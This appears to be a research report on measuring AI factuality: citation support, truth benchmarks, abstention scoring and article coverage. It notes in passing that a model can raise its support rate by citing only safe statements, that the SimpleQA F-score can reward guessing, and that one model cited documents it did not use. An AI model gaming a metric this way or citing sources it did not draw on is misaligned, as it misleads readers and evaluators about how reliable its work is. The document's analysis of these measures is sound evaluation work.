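Suppose the first sentence about the lighthouse also cites a source F, which, like A, has only the opening date. ALCE's rules then treat both A and F as irrelevant, because B together with either one supports the whole sentence. Only B and C still count, so precision falls to 2 out of 6, or 33 percent. Liu, Zhang and Liang count a source that gives partial support if the citations together fully support the sentence and no single one does so alone. Under their rule A, B and F all count, so precision is 4 out of 6, or 67 percent. Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge that their ALCE rule penalises sources like A and F unfairly, but they kept it because they knew of no model that could reliably recognise partial support.

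Neither rule gives partial credit. If the citations together support only half of a sentence, the sentence and every citation attached to it fail.

Different precision rules can give very different results. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports results for the same systems under ALCE's rules and under a second set of rules. In one set-up, GPT-3.5's citation precision was 39.5 percent under ALCE's rules and 72.3 percent under the second set, which moved the model from last place among seven to fourth. Its citation recall hardly changed, at 23.7 and 26.1 percent. Recall is probably safer to compare across studies than precision, but only if the studies treat uncited sentences the same way.

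In both ALCE and the search-engine study, an uncited sentence counts as a failure for recall but does not affect precision. If the lighthouse text gained three more sentences with no footnotes, its citation recall would fall from 67 to 33 percent and its precision would stay at 60 percent. A study that checks only cited sentences would leave out the new ones, so a model can raise its support rate in such a study by citing only its safest statements.

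Checking also fails when a program can't open the cited page. *ScholarGym* (2026) cites earlier work in which failures often came from websites that block automated visitors or respond too slowly, rather than from the model's mistakes. Counting citations to these pages as unsupported lowers the support rate, while leaving them out makes the rate depend on which sites programs can open. ALCE avoids the problem by giving every model the same fixed collection of passages, each about 100 words long. The passages for two of its three question sets come from a copy of Wikipedia saved in December 2018.

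Unreadable pages can't explain much of the lack of support for claims by the leading models that Onweller and colleagues tested. At least 94 percent of these models' links worked, so counting every failed link as unsupported would lower a score by at most 6 points. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the pages supported only 47.7 percent of its claims. How failed links are counted matters more for weaker models. Only 80.8 percent of Llama 4 Maverick's links worked, and its support rate was 34.3 percent. If that rate counts every dead link as a failure, excluding those links would raise it to about 42 percent.

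### Four search engines in 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang ran 1,450 queries on each of four search engines that answer in text with footnotes. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from the entrance exam of an Oxford college. They saved the answers in February and March 2023, and 34 people judged them. Three people judged each answer in a sample of 250, and any two of them agreed more than 82 percent of the time.

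The study takes its main idea, verifiability, from Wikipedia, where a core policy requires the sources given for a statement to fully support it. On average, the engines' citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of sentences, and only 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

The first rate is a share of all sentences that make a claim about the world, including those with no citation, while the second is a share of all citations. This means that 48.5 percent of those sentences lacked full support and 25.5 percent of citations failed. Both are error rates for the same answers, so quoting either alone as "the error rate" would be misleading.

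| Search engine | Sentences with full support (%) | Citations that support their sentence (%) | Usefulness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

Both headline rates are plain averages of the four engines. YouChat, which often gave no citations, lowers the average share of supported sentences from 65 percent to 51.5 percent, and no engine scored near 51.5 percent.

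The rate of support also varied with the type of question. The engines' citations fully supported 63.4 percent of sentences in answers to Google searches that had a short factual answer on Wikipedia, and 44.3 percent in answers to the essay questions. Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect that the engines found fewer relevant pages for the essay questions and wrote unsupported sentences instead. An encyclopedia article would contain sentences like those in both sets of answers, though probably more like the factual ones.

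The people who judged the answers rated engines with less accurate citations as more useful. The correlation was –0.96, but it seems to have been calculated from only four data points, since the four engines' averages are enough to reproduce it. The explanation offered is more convincing than the correlation. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased the pages it cited, which makes a citation accurate even if the sentence has little to do with the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution.

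### Copied answers and remembered answers

ALCE includes a test of copying. For each question, Gao, Yen and colleagues took the top-ranked search result, presented its first two sentences as the answer and cited the passage. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7 percent, but the answers contained only 18.9 percent of the facts that the questions called for, compared with 40.4 percent for ChatGPT. Simple copying can therefore achieve a high support rate while leaving out most of the facts needed.

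Gao, Yen and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer from memory, without any passages, and then used a program to find and cite the passage that best matched each sentence. These answers contained 38.3 percent of the expected facts, nearly as many as the answers ChatGPT wrote when given five passages. Their citation recall was 26.7 percent, compared with 73.6 percent for the answers written from passages. When the researchers read the answers written from memory, they found that many were correct but didn't resemble any passage the search had returned. The 26.7 percent figure therefore greatly understates the accuracy of these answers.

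Scores also depended on the type of question. With five passages, GPT-4 had a citation recall of 68.5 percent on ambiguous factual questions and 44.0 percent on "explain like I'm five" questions from Reddit. Its recall was 25.9 percent on questions that ask for a list, such as the films an actor appeared in, with each item counted as a statement. The judging program's decisions on whether a sentence was fully supported matched human judgments 85.1 percent of the time, and its average scores were close to those people gave.

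### The 30 percent in SourceCheckup

Wu and colleagues automated the same check for medical answers in a system called SourceCheckup. They found that about 30 percent of the statements by GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the sources it cited. This is an error rate, whereas ChatGPT's 26.7 percent when answering from memory and GPT-4's 25.9 percent on lists are the shares that passed.

The system also produced a much larger figure: between 50 and 90 percent of responses from the seven models tested were not fully supported (noted in Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*). One unsupported statement makes a response fail, so long answers will fail more often than short ones, even if their statements are equally reliable.

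Peng and Feng point out that a working link did not ensure that the source fully supported the statement, even for models that retrieve documents before they answer.

The search-engine audit's 48.5 percent of sentences and GPT-4o's 30 percent of statements were measured too differently for the drop to show progress over two years. The audit used human judges, general questions and whole sentences, while the GPT-4o study used a model judge and medical questions. The 48.5 percent also includes YouChat's many uncited sentences.

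### Deep research agents

Agents that write long reports from hundreds of pages needed new tests. *DeepResearch Bench* contains 100 PhD-level tasks in 22 fields. The benchmark's designers chose the mix of topics after analysing more than 96,000 user questions, according to *OpenJarvis* (2026), a study of AI systems for personal devices. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) object that many of these tasks don't specify an audience, a format or a clear scope, so different systems, or the same system on different attempts, may interpret a task differently. They wrote 100 tasks of their own, which took over 1,500 hours of human work, and tested 17 systems on them.

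*LiveResearchBench* separately scores whether a report attaches its citations to the right claims and whether the cited pages support those claims. Two model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, grade each report, and the final score is the average of their scores. Wang, Ming and colleagues first asked for a single mark out of ten, but the judges overlooked individual errors in reports that seemed good overall, so they now check for specific mistakes, such as broken links, irrelevant pages and claims that the cited page doesn't support. Even the strongest systems made citation errors.

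Onweller and colleagues took their questions from *DeepResearch Bench* and from BrowseComp, a set of hard search problems. Their results show how much a support rate can differ from the rates on the two easier checks.

| Model | Links that work (%) | Pages on topic (%) | Claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
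| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. Some of these differences may be noise, because each model may have been tested on only 30 questions. The study drew on 130, but the share of questions on which each model produced a report with valid citations is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3 or 96.7 percent, and several of these shares are impossible with 130 questions. The support rates are also averages over claims, so a few long reports could strongly affect them.

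Treating a footnote as the source for all the uncited sentences before it probably lowers the rates as well. If a model writes two sentences of background from general knowledge and then a sourced sentence, the cited page has to support all three. The size of this effect is hard to estimate and would vary with a model's writing habits.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many search-tool calls an agent could make. With two calls, the cited pages supported 79 percent of GPT-5.4's claims and 80 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's. With 150 calls, the rates were 17 and 58 percent. The average fall was 42 percentage points, or over half of the starting values, although the study reports it as 42 percent. At every setting, at least 92 percent of links worked and at least 92 percent of pages were on topic, so the models evidently kept finding suitable pages but got worse at matching claims to them.

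The study attributes the fall to information overload. That seems plausible, but an agent that searches more may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The two parts of the study also don't fully match. In the main comparison, 83.9 percent of the pages Opus 4.6 cited were on topic, but the figure was 92 percent or more at every search limit, so the questions or the settings must have differed. GPT-5.4's fall is too large to be explained by that kind of variation. Whether other models would fall as far is unknown.

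### Quotations from 102 articles

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested tools available in July and August 2026, supplying the sources so that the tools didn't have to search for them. Each tool received PDFs of the 102 articles behind a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The tools were two coding agents, Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5), and Google's document assistant NotebookLM. Each had to build a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and its page number.

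A script then searched the PDFs for all 302 quotations, ignoring differences in spacing and hyphenation, and found 295 word for word.

| Tool | Quotations | Word for word | Exact quotations on the page given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Code | 101 | 101 | 98 |
| NotebookLM | 101 | 94 | 42 |

NotebookLM's other seven quotations came from the right articles, but it had dropped or changed words without marking the change.

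This result is far better than any support rate for a deep research agent, but the task was also far easier. The tools had the right documents, had no web access and only had to copy a passage, while a deep research agent has to combine and rephrase its sources. The test also covered only one topic, with one run per tool.

The tools could quote an article exactly and still misclassify it. The database also had to record whether each article discussed the Spanish plume or only mentioned it. All three tools identified the 18 articles that the published review classed as discussing it, but of the 84 that only mentioned it, Claude Code wrongly put 34 in the same group, NotebookLM 65 and Codex 66. Anyone who relied on those entries would think the literature discusses the subject far more than it does, even though nearly every row has a genuine quotation.

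Each tool then wrote a synthesis of the articles, and one expert checked the direct quotations. For Claude Code, the expert checked only the first two of ten themes, where all the quotations were accurate. Codex used no direct quotations. NotebookLM used two and cited both incorrectly. It attributed one to an article that doesn't contain it (the sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript) and gave the wrong page for the other.

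One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer. A support check would pass that sentence because several of the articles describe it that way too. It took an expert to notice the mistake: the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism defines the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer.

### Citing a page without drawing on it

None of these checks can show that a model took a statement from the page it cites, and Khan and Bhuyan's experiment with the Batman cartoon suggested that sometimes it didn't. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) looked inside a model for the reason.

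The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internal calculations they could inspect and change. For each question, they ran it once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They instructed it to add a citation only if it used the document. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop, which ends the sentence. If copying a part changes these likelihoods, that part helps determine whether the model cites.

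One of the most influential parts was the model's internal state at the name in the question. For example, one run pairs the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The question is the same in both runs, but the state at the word "Uganda" differs because only one of the documents has already mentioned the country. Copying that state alone from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The model seems to check whether the name in the question also appears in the document, which is a reasonable clue that the document is relevant but no evidence that the answer came from it.

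Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal state at the answer was not among the parts that most affected its citation. They had expected it to matter a great deal, as it should if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there.

They could also change the citations with little effect on the answers. Strengthening the parts of the model that promote citing by a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90 percent of missing citations and had a negligible effect on the answers' accuracy. Weakening the parts that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 citations that should not have been there, with a minor loss of accuracy. This is the best evidence in the study that citing and answering are separable, though 13 cases is a small number.

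The parts of the model that affect its citations evidently affect its answers too, even though citing and answering are separable. On harder questions with several documents each, strengthening these parts raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1 to 2.4 percent, and the share of correct answers from 55 to 64 percent. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't tell how far the two processes overlap. Nobody knows yet whether the much larger models in commercial products cite in the same way.

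## Checking whether the statement is true

Evaluators check whether a statement is true, and not just whether its source supports it, by comparing it with a reference selected independently of the model, such as Wikipedia, a fresh web search or a list of agreed answers. The results depend heavily on which facts they check. In 2023 GPT-4 answered 31 percent of the questions on one test correctly, and in late 2026 a leading model answered 68 percent correctly on another, but the two sets of questions have little in common.

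### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Paid workers split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a second group looked these up in the English Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

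The score, also called FActScore, takes two steps:

- f(*y*) = the number of atomic facts in biography *y* that Wikipedia supports, divided by the number of atomic facts in *y*.
- FActScore = the average of f(*y*) over the biographies that the model agreed to write.

InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, scored 42.5 percent. ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent, and Perplexity, which searched the web first, scored 71.5 percent.

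| System | Supported (%) | Not supported (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Declined to answer (%) | FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 58.3 |
| Perplexity | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 71.5 |

The score leaves out refusals but counts irrelevant facts as failures. Perplexity failed on 28.5 percent of its facts, but more than half of those failures were irrelevant facts, many copied from search results. Without the irrelevant facts, its score would be about 85 percent.

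"Not supported" doesn't always mean false either. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported statements and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. Another seven were missing from pages that would probably have mentioned them if they were true, five were matters of opinion, and three had been mislabeled by the people checking. In one case Wikipedia contradicted itself. Some later studies therefore report a conflict rate, which counts only contradictions.

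Perplexity attached citations to 36.0 percent of its supported sentences and 37.6 percent of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not help readers tell which sentences to trust.

All three systems did worse on obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the best-known group to 16 percent for the least-known, and Perplexity's fell by half even though it could look people up. Facts near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that basic details such as nationality tend to come first and appear more often in the training text, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

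Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the team also wrote a program to do it. The best version for each system came within 2 percentage points of the human score. The program rated GPT-4 about as accurate as ChatGPT, but GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per biography, compared with 37 for ChatGPT. FActScore gives no credit for the extra facts because it measures only precision. In one example, a biography of Mary I of England had few errors but left out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

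### Rewarding length as well as accuracy

A 2024 paper, *Long-form factuality in large language models*, added a measure of recall. It introduced LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers, and SAFE, a program that grades the answers. SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into facts, search Google for evidence on each one, and decide whether the results support that fact.

If an answer contains *S* supported facts and *N* unsupported ones, then:

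- precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)
- recall at *K* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*
- F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if *S* is 0

The evaluator has to choose *K*, the number of correct facts a reader would want. This choice can decide which of two articles scores higher. Suppose one model writes a short article on the lighthouse with 40 correct facts and 10 wrong ones, and another writes a long article with 90 correct and 60 wrong.

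| Article | Precision (%) | F1@20 (%) | F1@64 (%) | F1@178 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 40 right, 10 wrong | 80 | 89 | 70 | 35 |
| Long: 90 right, 60 wrong | 60 | 75 | 75 | 55 |

The short article scores higher if *K* is 20, but the long one scores higher if *K* is 64 or 178, despite having six times as many errors. Recall at *K* is also much easier to satisfy than coverage, because any correct fact counts. An article with 64 correct details about the lighthouse's paintwork would get full recall at *K* = 64 without mentioning the fire.

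*HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark, summarises the original results. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@*K* scores, at 95.0 percent for *K* = 64 and 66.4 percent for *K* = 178. Both scores are consistent with about 90 correct facts per answer, which is above the first target and about half of the second. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8 percent, but its F1@64 was only 73.5 percent, probably because its answers contained about 40 correct facts each. Treating the remaining 26.5 percent as the share of its facts that were wrong would overstate its error rate almost fourfold.

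*FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search and compared the results. The number of supported facts per answer correlated closely with SAFE's (0.93), but the number of unsupported facts correlated less closely (0.82). *FactAlign* calls the effect of the change very small, which seems to understate it a little if the aim is to count errors. Like the original study, it told models to give as many details and examples as possible, so the scores are for unusually long answers.

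A newer method gives each answer a single pass or fail. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents four tests, one of which asks questions about images. For that test, people listed the essential facts for each question, and an answer passes only if it covers them and contains no contradictions. Of GPT-5's answers, 64.7 percent were free of contradictions and 59.9 percent covered the essential facts, but only 44.1 percent met both conditions. The pass rate is a share of whole answers, so it can't be compared with a FActScore, which counts single facts.

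### Popular and obscure subjects

Short questions with a single answer are much easier to grade than biographies. Half of the questions in *Head-to-Tail* come from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and the rest are about films, books and academic research. Sun and colleagues ranked the subjects by popularity and split each ranking into a "head", "torso" and "tail", each with a third of the total popularity. The head therefore contains only about 0.01 percent of film titles, while the tail contains more than 99.9 percent.

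GPT-4's overall accuracy of 30.9 percent covers all of these subjects, but the DBpedia half is probably a better guide to its accuracy on encyclopedic facts. GPT-4 answered 37.1 percent of the DBpedia questions correctly and about 25 percent incorrectly. Its accuracy on them fell from 47.6 percent for the head to 27.3 percent for the tail. It did worst on academic questions, answering 10.0 percent correctly.

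Models answer more accurately about popular subjects, but they still make many mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered only 46.0 percent of questions about the most popular tenth of the head. Some questions were hard because a more famous subject had the same name. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with that title. The correct answer was Stuart Woods.

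Models also differ in what they do when they lack a fact. GPT-4 gave wrong answers to 23.3 percent of head questions and 15.9 percent of tail questions, because it answered "unsure" more often about obscure subjects. Llama 2 70B's share of wrong answers rose from 30.3 percent on head questions to 38.6 percent on tail questions.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, gave four answers to each new question, and the question's writer could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. GPT-4o got 38.2 percent of the questions right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9 percent. These scores do not estimate how often the models are right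 in everyday use, because the questions were selected for being difficult.

Most of the questions are encyclopedic, and Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of them. The answers must not change over time, which excludes many of the facts that chatbots get wrong about the news. Two people working independently had to give the same answer to each question, and Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of the questions are still flawed.

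Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found further problems with the original set, such as 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They removed near-duplicates, questions with conflicting sources and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages, which left 1,073 questions. They also accepted a range of values for many numerical answers.

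The designers of a test can change a model's score even when the model's knowledge stays the same. Correcting the answers had raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4 percent. To leave room for improvement, Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6 percent.

Other tests select for difficulty too. For the closed-book part of FACTS, Cheng and colleagues chose the least common of the subjects that interest many users and kept only questions that were hard for a group of open models. The resulting 2,104 questions all have answers in Wikipedia. *AA-Omniscience* also filters its questions by difficulty. *Head-to-Tail* is an exception, since Sun and colleagues sampled at random within each popularity group.

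Results are very different for easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time, a stricter standard than one correct answer. The best model scored 92.4 percent. Everyday questions presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, but finding out where would require a sample of what people actually ask.

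### How abstention changes the score

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 30 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 50. Then suppose it has to guess on those 50 and gets 10 right.

| Measure | How to calculate it | May decline | Must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right / all questions | 30% | 40% |
| Accuracy among attempts | Right / (right + wrong) | 60% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate in *Head-to-Tail* | Wrong / all questions | 20% | 60% |
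| Hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience* | Wrong / all questions not answered correctly | 29% | 100% |
| F-score in SimpleQA | Harmonic mean of the first two rows | 40% | 40% |
| Omniscience Index | (Right – wrong) / all questions × 100 | 10 | –20 |

When the model may decline to answer, three of these measures fall between 20 and 30 percent. They are the share it got right and two error rates with different denominators. Guessing improves accuracy but triples the number of wrong answers. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues removed "unsure" as an option in an experiment, ChatGPT's share of wrong answers rose by 13 percentage points.

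The F-score was meant to combine accuracy with caution, but it is 40 percent in both columns. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it can reward guessing. The formula is equivalent to 2 × right / (all questions + attempts), so one more guess adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice its chance of being right to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, which means more than 20 percent when the F-score is 40 percent.

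Models with nearly the same F-score can have very different error rates. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 had an F-score of 28.3 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.2 percent. Opus attempted only 35.5 percent of the questions and got about 16 percent of the full set wrong, while Flash attempted nearly all of them and got about 69 percent wrong. Flash gave more correct answers, 27.8 percent against 19.2, but a reader who couldn't check them would have been much better off with Opus.

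Wei and colleagues suggest instead deducting a fixed number of points for each wrong answer. If the deduction is nine points, a model scores above zero only if more than 90 percent of its attempts are right, and no model they tested reached that level. The Omniscience Index deducts one point. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models in the original *AA-Omniscience* results. The model that declined most often still attempted 42 percent of the questions.

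Different definitions of "hallucination rate" are easy to confuse. An article on DeepLearning.AI's website, *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the AA-Omniscience rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54 percent and a rate of 88 percent, which is impossible under that definition because the two add up to more than 100 percent. The benchmark itself defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among questions the model didn't answer correctly. By that definition, Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 88 percent of the remaining 46 percent, or about 40 of every 100 questions, which fits the index score of 13 in the same article.

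### Closed-book scores in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* has the most recent scores because Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, adds new models as they appear. Its 6,000 original questions come from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. They are more specialised than most encyclopedia content, and *AA-Omniscience* aimed for questions only an expert could answer. The instructions tell models that declining to answer is better than giving a wrong answer.

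In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on the AA-Omniscience test, at 39 percent. By April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had reached 57 percent. In October, a new version of the test dropped the questions that had become too easy. Most models scored lower on it, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 68 percent. Because the new version is harder, the rise from 39 to 68 percent probably understates the improvement.

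The table compares these scores with older ones that people still quote. Some of the shares of wrong answers are calculated from other published figures. For example, Fable 5.1's index score is 46, so it must have answered 22 percent of the questions wrong (68 minus 46).

| Date | Test | Model | Search | Right (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Head-to-Tail* | GPT-4 | No | 30.9 | 19.7 |
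| 2024 | SimpleQA | GPT-4o | No | 38.2 | 60.8 |
| September 2025 | SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| November 2025 | *AA-Omniscience* | GPT-5 | No | 39 | 49 |
| December 2025 | FACTS, closed-book | Gemini 3 Pro | No | 76.4 | – |
| December 2025 | FACTS, search | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 83.8 | – |
| April 2026 | *AA-Omniscience* | GPT-5.5 | No | 57 | – |
| Late 2026 | *AA-Omniscience* v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 68 | about 22 |
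| Late 2026 | *AA-Omniscience* v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | No | about 59 | about 5 |

Only rows for the same version of the same test are directly comparable. For example, GPT-4 had a smaller share of wrong answers in 2023 than Fable 5.1 had in 2026, but GPT-4 was tested on different questions and declined to answer about half of them.

The last two rows show that the leading models still handle uncertainty very differently. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but it gave a wrong answer to more than two thirds of the rest. For Gemini 4 Carbon this share, the hallucination rate, was 11 percent, because it usually declined or gave only a partial answer instead. About 93 percent of Carbon's full answers were right, compared with about 76 percent of Fable 5.1's. Carbon also had the highest index score, 54. Google was giving only selected users access to the model when Artificial Analysis'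 *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) came out in late October.

Models with low hallucination rates used to have limited knowledge. In the first round of results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26 percent but an accuracy of only 16 percent. Carbon has a lower hallucination rate and answers far more questions correctly.

Not all newer models behave like Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in mid-November, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's hallucination rate was 59 percent. If it answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, that rate works out to roughly 20 wrong answers per 100.

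### The same models with search

The gaps between models are much smaller when the models can search. FACTS has separate question sets for closed-book and search-enabled models, and its December 2025 results cover both.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy (%) | Accuracy with search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 |
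| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |

Across all 15 models, closed-book accuracy ranged from 15.8 to 76.4 percent, and accuracy with search from 60.0 to 83.8 percent. The closed-book and search questions differ, so the gap within a row doesn't measure exactly how much search helped. Claude 4.5 Opus's low closed-book score may also reflect caution, since earlier Claude models declined most of the questions in SimpleQA Verified.

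Search makes an even larger difference on SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues report that models score almost perfectly when they can use tools, and they recommend the test only for measuring recall without tools. The FACTS questions were still hard for models with search in December 2025, but those results include no models from 2026.

The overall FACTS score, 68.8 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, is the average of four tests, including the one on images and another that checks whether an answer agrees with a document supplied by the evaluator. The document test measures support rather than truth, so the overall score does not measure truth alone.

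### From short answers to articles

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that answers short questions well also writes accurate long texts. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested this by asking 16 models for the same facts alone and as part of a longer request. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life.

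Across 600 queries, the short and long answers differed systematically. Accuracy depended on where a fact appeared in the long answer, much as Min and colleagues had found in biographies. An answer was also more likely to be correct when the previous one was correct than when it was wrong. A model's score on separate questions is therefore an uncertain guide to the share of true statements in an article, even when both cover the same facts.

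## Checking how much an AI-written article leaves out

Checks on individual statements can't detect omissions, so some evaluators also measure coverage, the share of a human-written article's facts that appear in the model's version. Coverage is low even for systems that search the web at length. In a test from early 2026, nine of eleven systems covered between 20.7 and 30.8 percent of the facts in Wikipedia's articles.

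### STORM and FreshWiki

Most earlier programs for writing Wikipedia articles started from an outline or sources that people supplied. In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave their system, STORM, only a topic.

STORM begins by listing related topics and reading the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles. It uses these to derive five perspectives on the article's topic, then adds a sixth for basic facts. For an Olympic opening ceremony, one perspective might be an event planner's, which would lead to questions about transport and budgets. For each perspective, the model simulates a conversation of up to five rounds between a Wikipedia writer who asks questions and an expert who answers them from web pages. A filter removes sites considered unreliable under Wikipedia's guidelines.

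Next, the model drafts an outline from memory and revises it using the conversations. It writes each section from the collected pages that best match the section's headings. Finally, it deletes repetition and adds a summary at the top.

To test STORM, Shao and colleagues built a dataset called FreshWiki from the 100 most-edited Wikipedia pages of each month between February 2022 and September 2023. They kept only articles created or heavily rewritten after the models' training data ended, and automatically rated at Wikipedia's "B" grade or higher. For the main experiment, they drew 100 articles of up to 3,000 words, limited STORM's articles to about the same length, and removed each original article from STORM's search results.

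They compared the results with the human-written articles in three ways. "Heading soft recall" measures how close the outline's headings are in meaning to the human ones, so "Construction" can count as a match for "Building history". "Heading entity recall" is the share of names in the human headings, such as people and places, that also appear in the outline. "Entity recall" is the same share for names in the full text. A language model also rated each article's coverage from 1 to 5.

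| Method (with GPT-4) | Heading soft recall (%) | Heading entity recall (%) | Entity recall, full article (%) | Coverage rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 87.7 | 34.8 | 5.1 | 4.16 |
| One search on the topic | 89.6 | 42.4 | 7.6 | 4.08 |
| The same, plus a search for each section | 89.6 | 42.4 | 12.6 | 4.70 |
| STORM | 92.7 | 45.9 | 14.1 | 4.88 |

STORM's coverage is therefore 93 percent, 14 percent or nearly perfect, depending on the measure. Heading scores differ little between methods, and even GPT-4 working from memory got 88 percent. This is probably because many headings, such as "Background" or "Reception", are easy to predict.

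Entity recall is much more demanding, but it measures whether names match, not whether facts do. If Wikipedia lists A. Dunmore as the author of a history of the lighthouse and the model's article lists Dunmore as the lighthouse's designer, the name still matches. A model that describes the architect correctly but doesn't name him gets no credit for the description.

Some of the missing names were found during the research but left out during the writing. When Shao and colleagues had the model write the whole article directly from the same research conversations, without an outline, entity recall fell from 14.1 to 7.4 percent.

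A small model classified 84.8 percent of STORM's sentences as supported by their cited sources, a far higher figure than STORM's entity recall. Most of the unsupported sentences contained improper inferences or inaccurate paraphrases of a source.

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors also read STORM's articles, and each compared one with the human-written version. They found the generated articles less informative overall, though one editor thought they had more depth than Wikipedia's. Seven of the ten said the articles sounded "emotional" or "unneutral", a tone that came from STORM's web sources. Some articles also connected unrelated facts. All ten editors still thought STORM would help them prepare an article.

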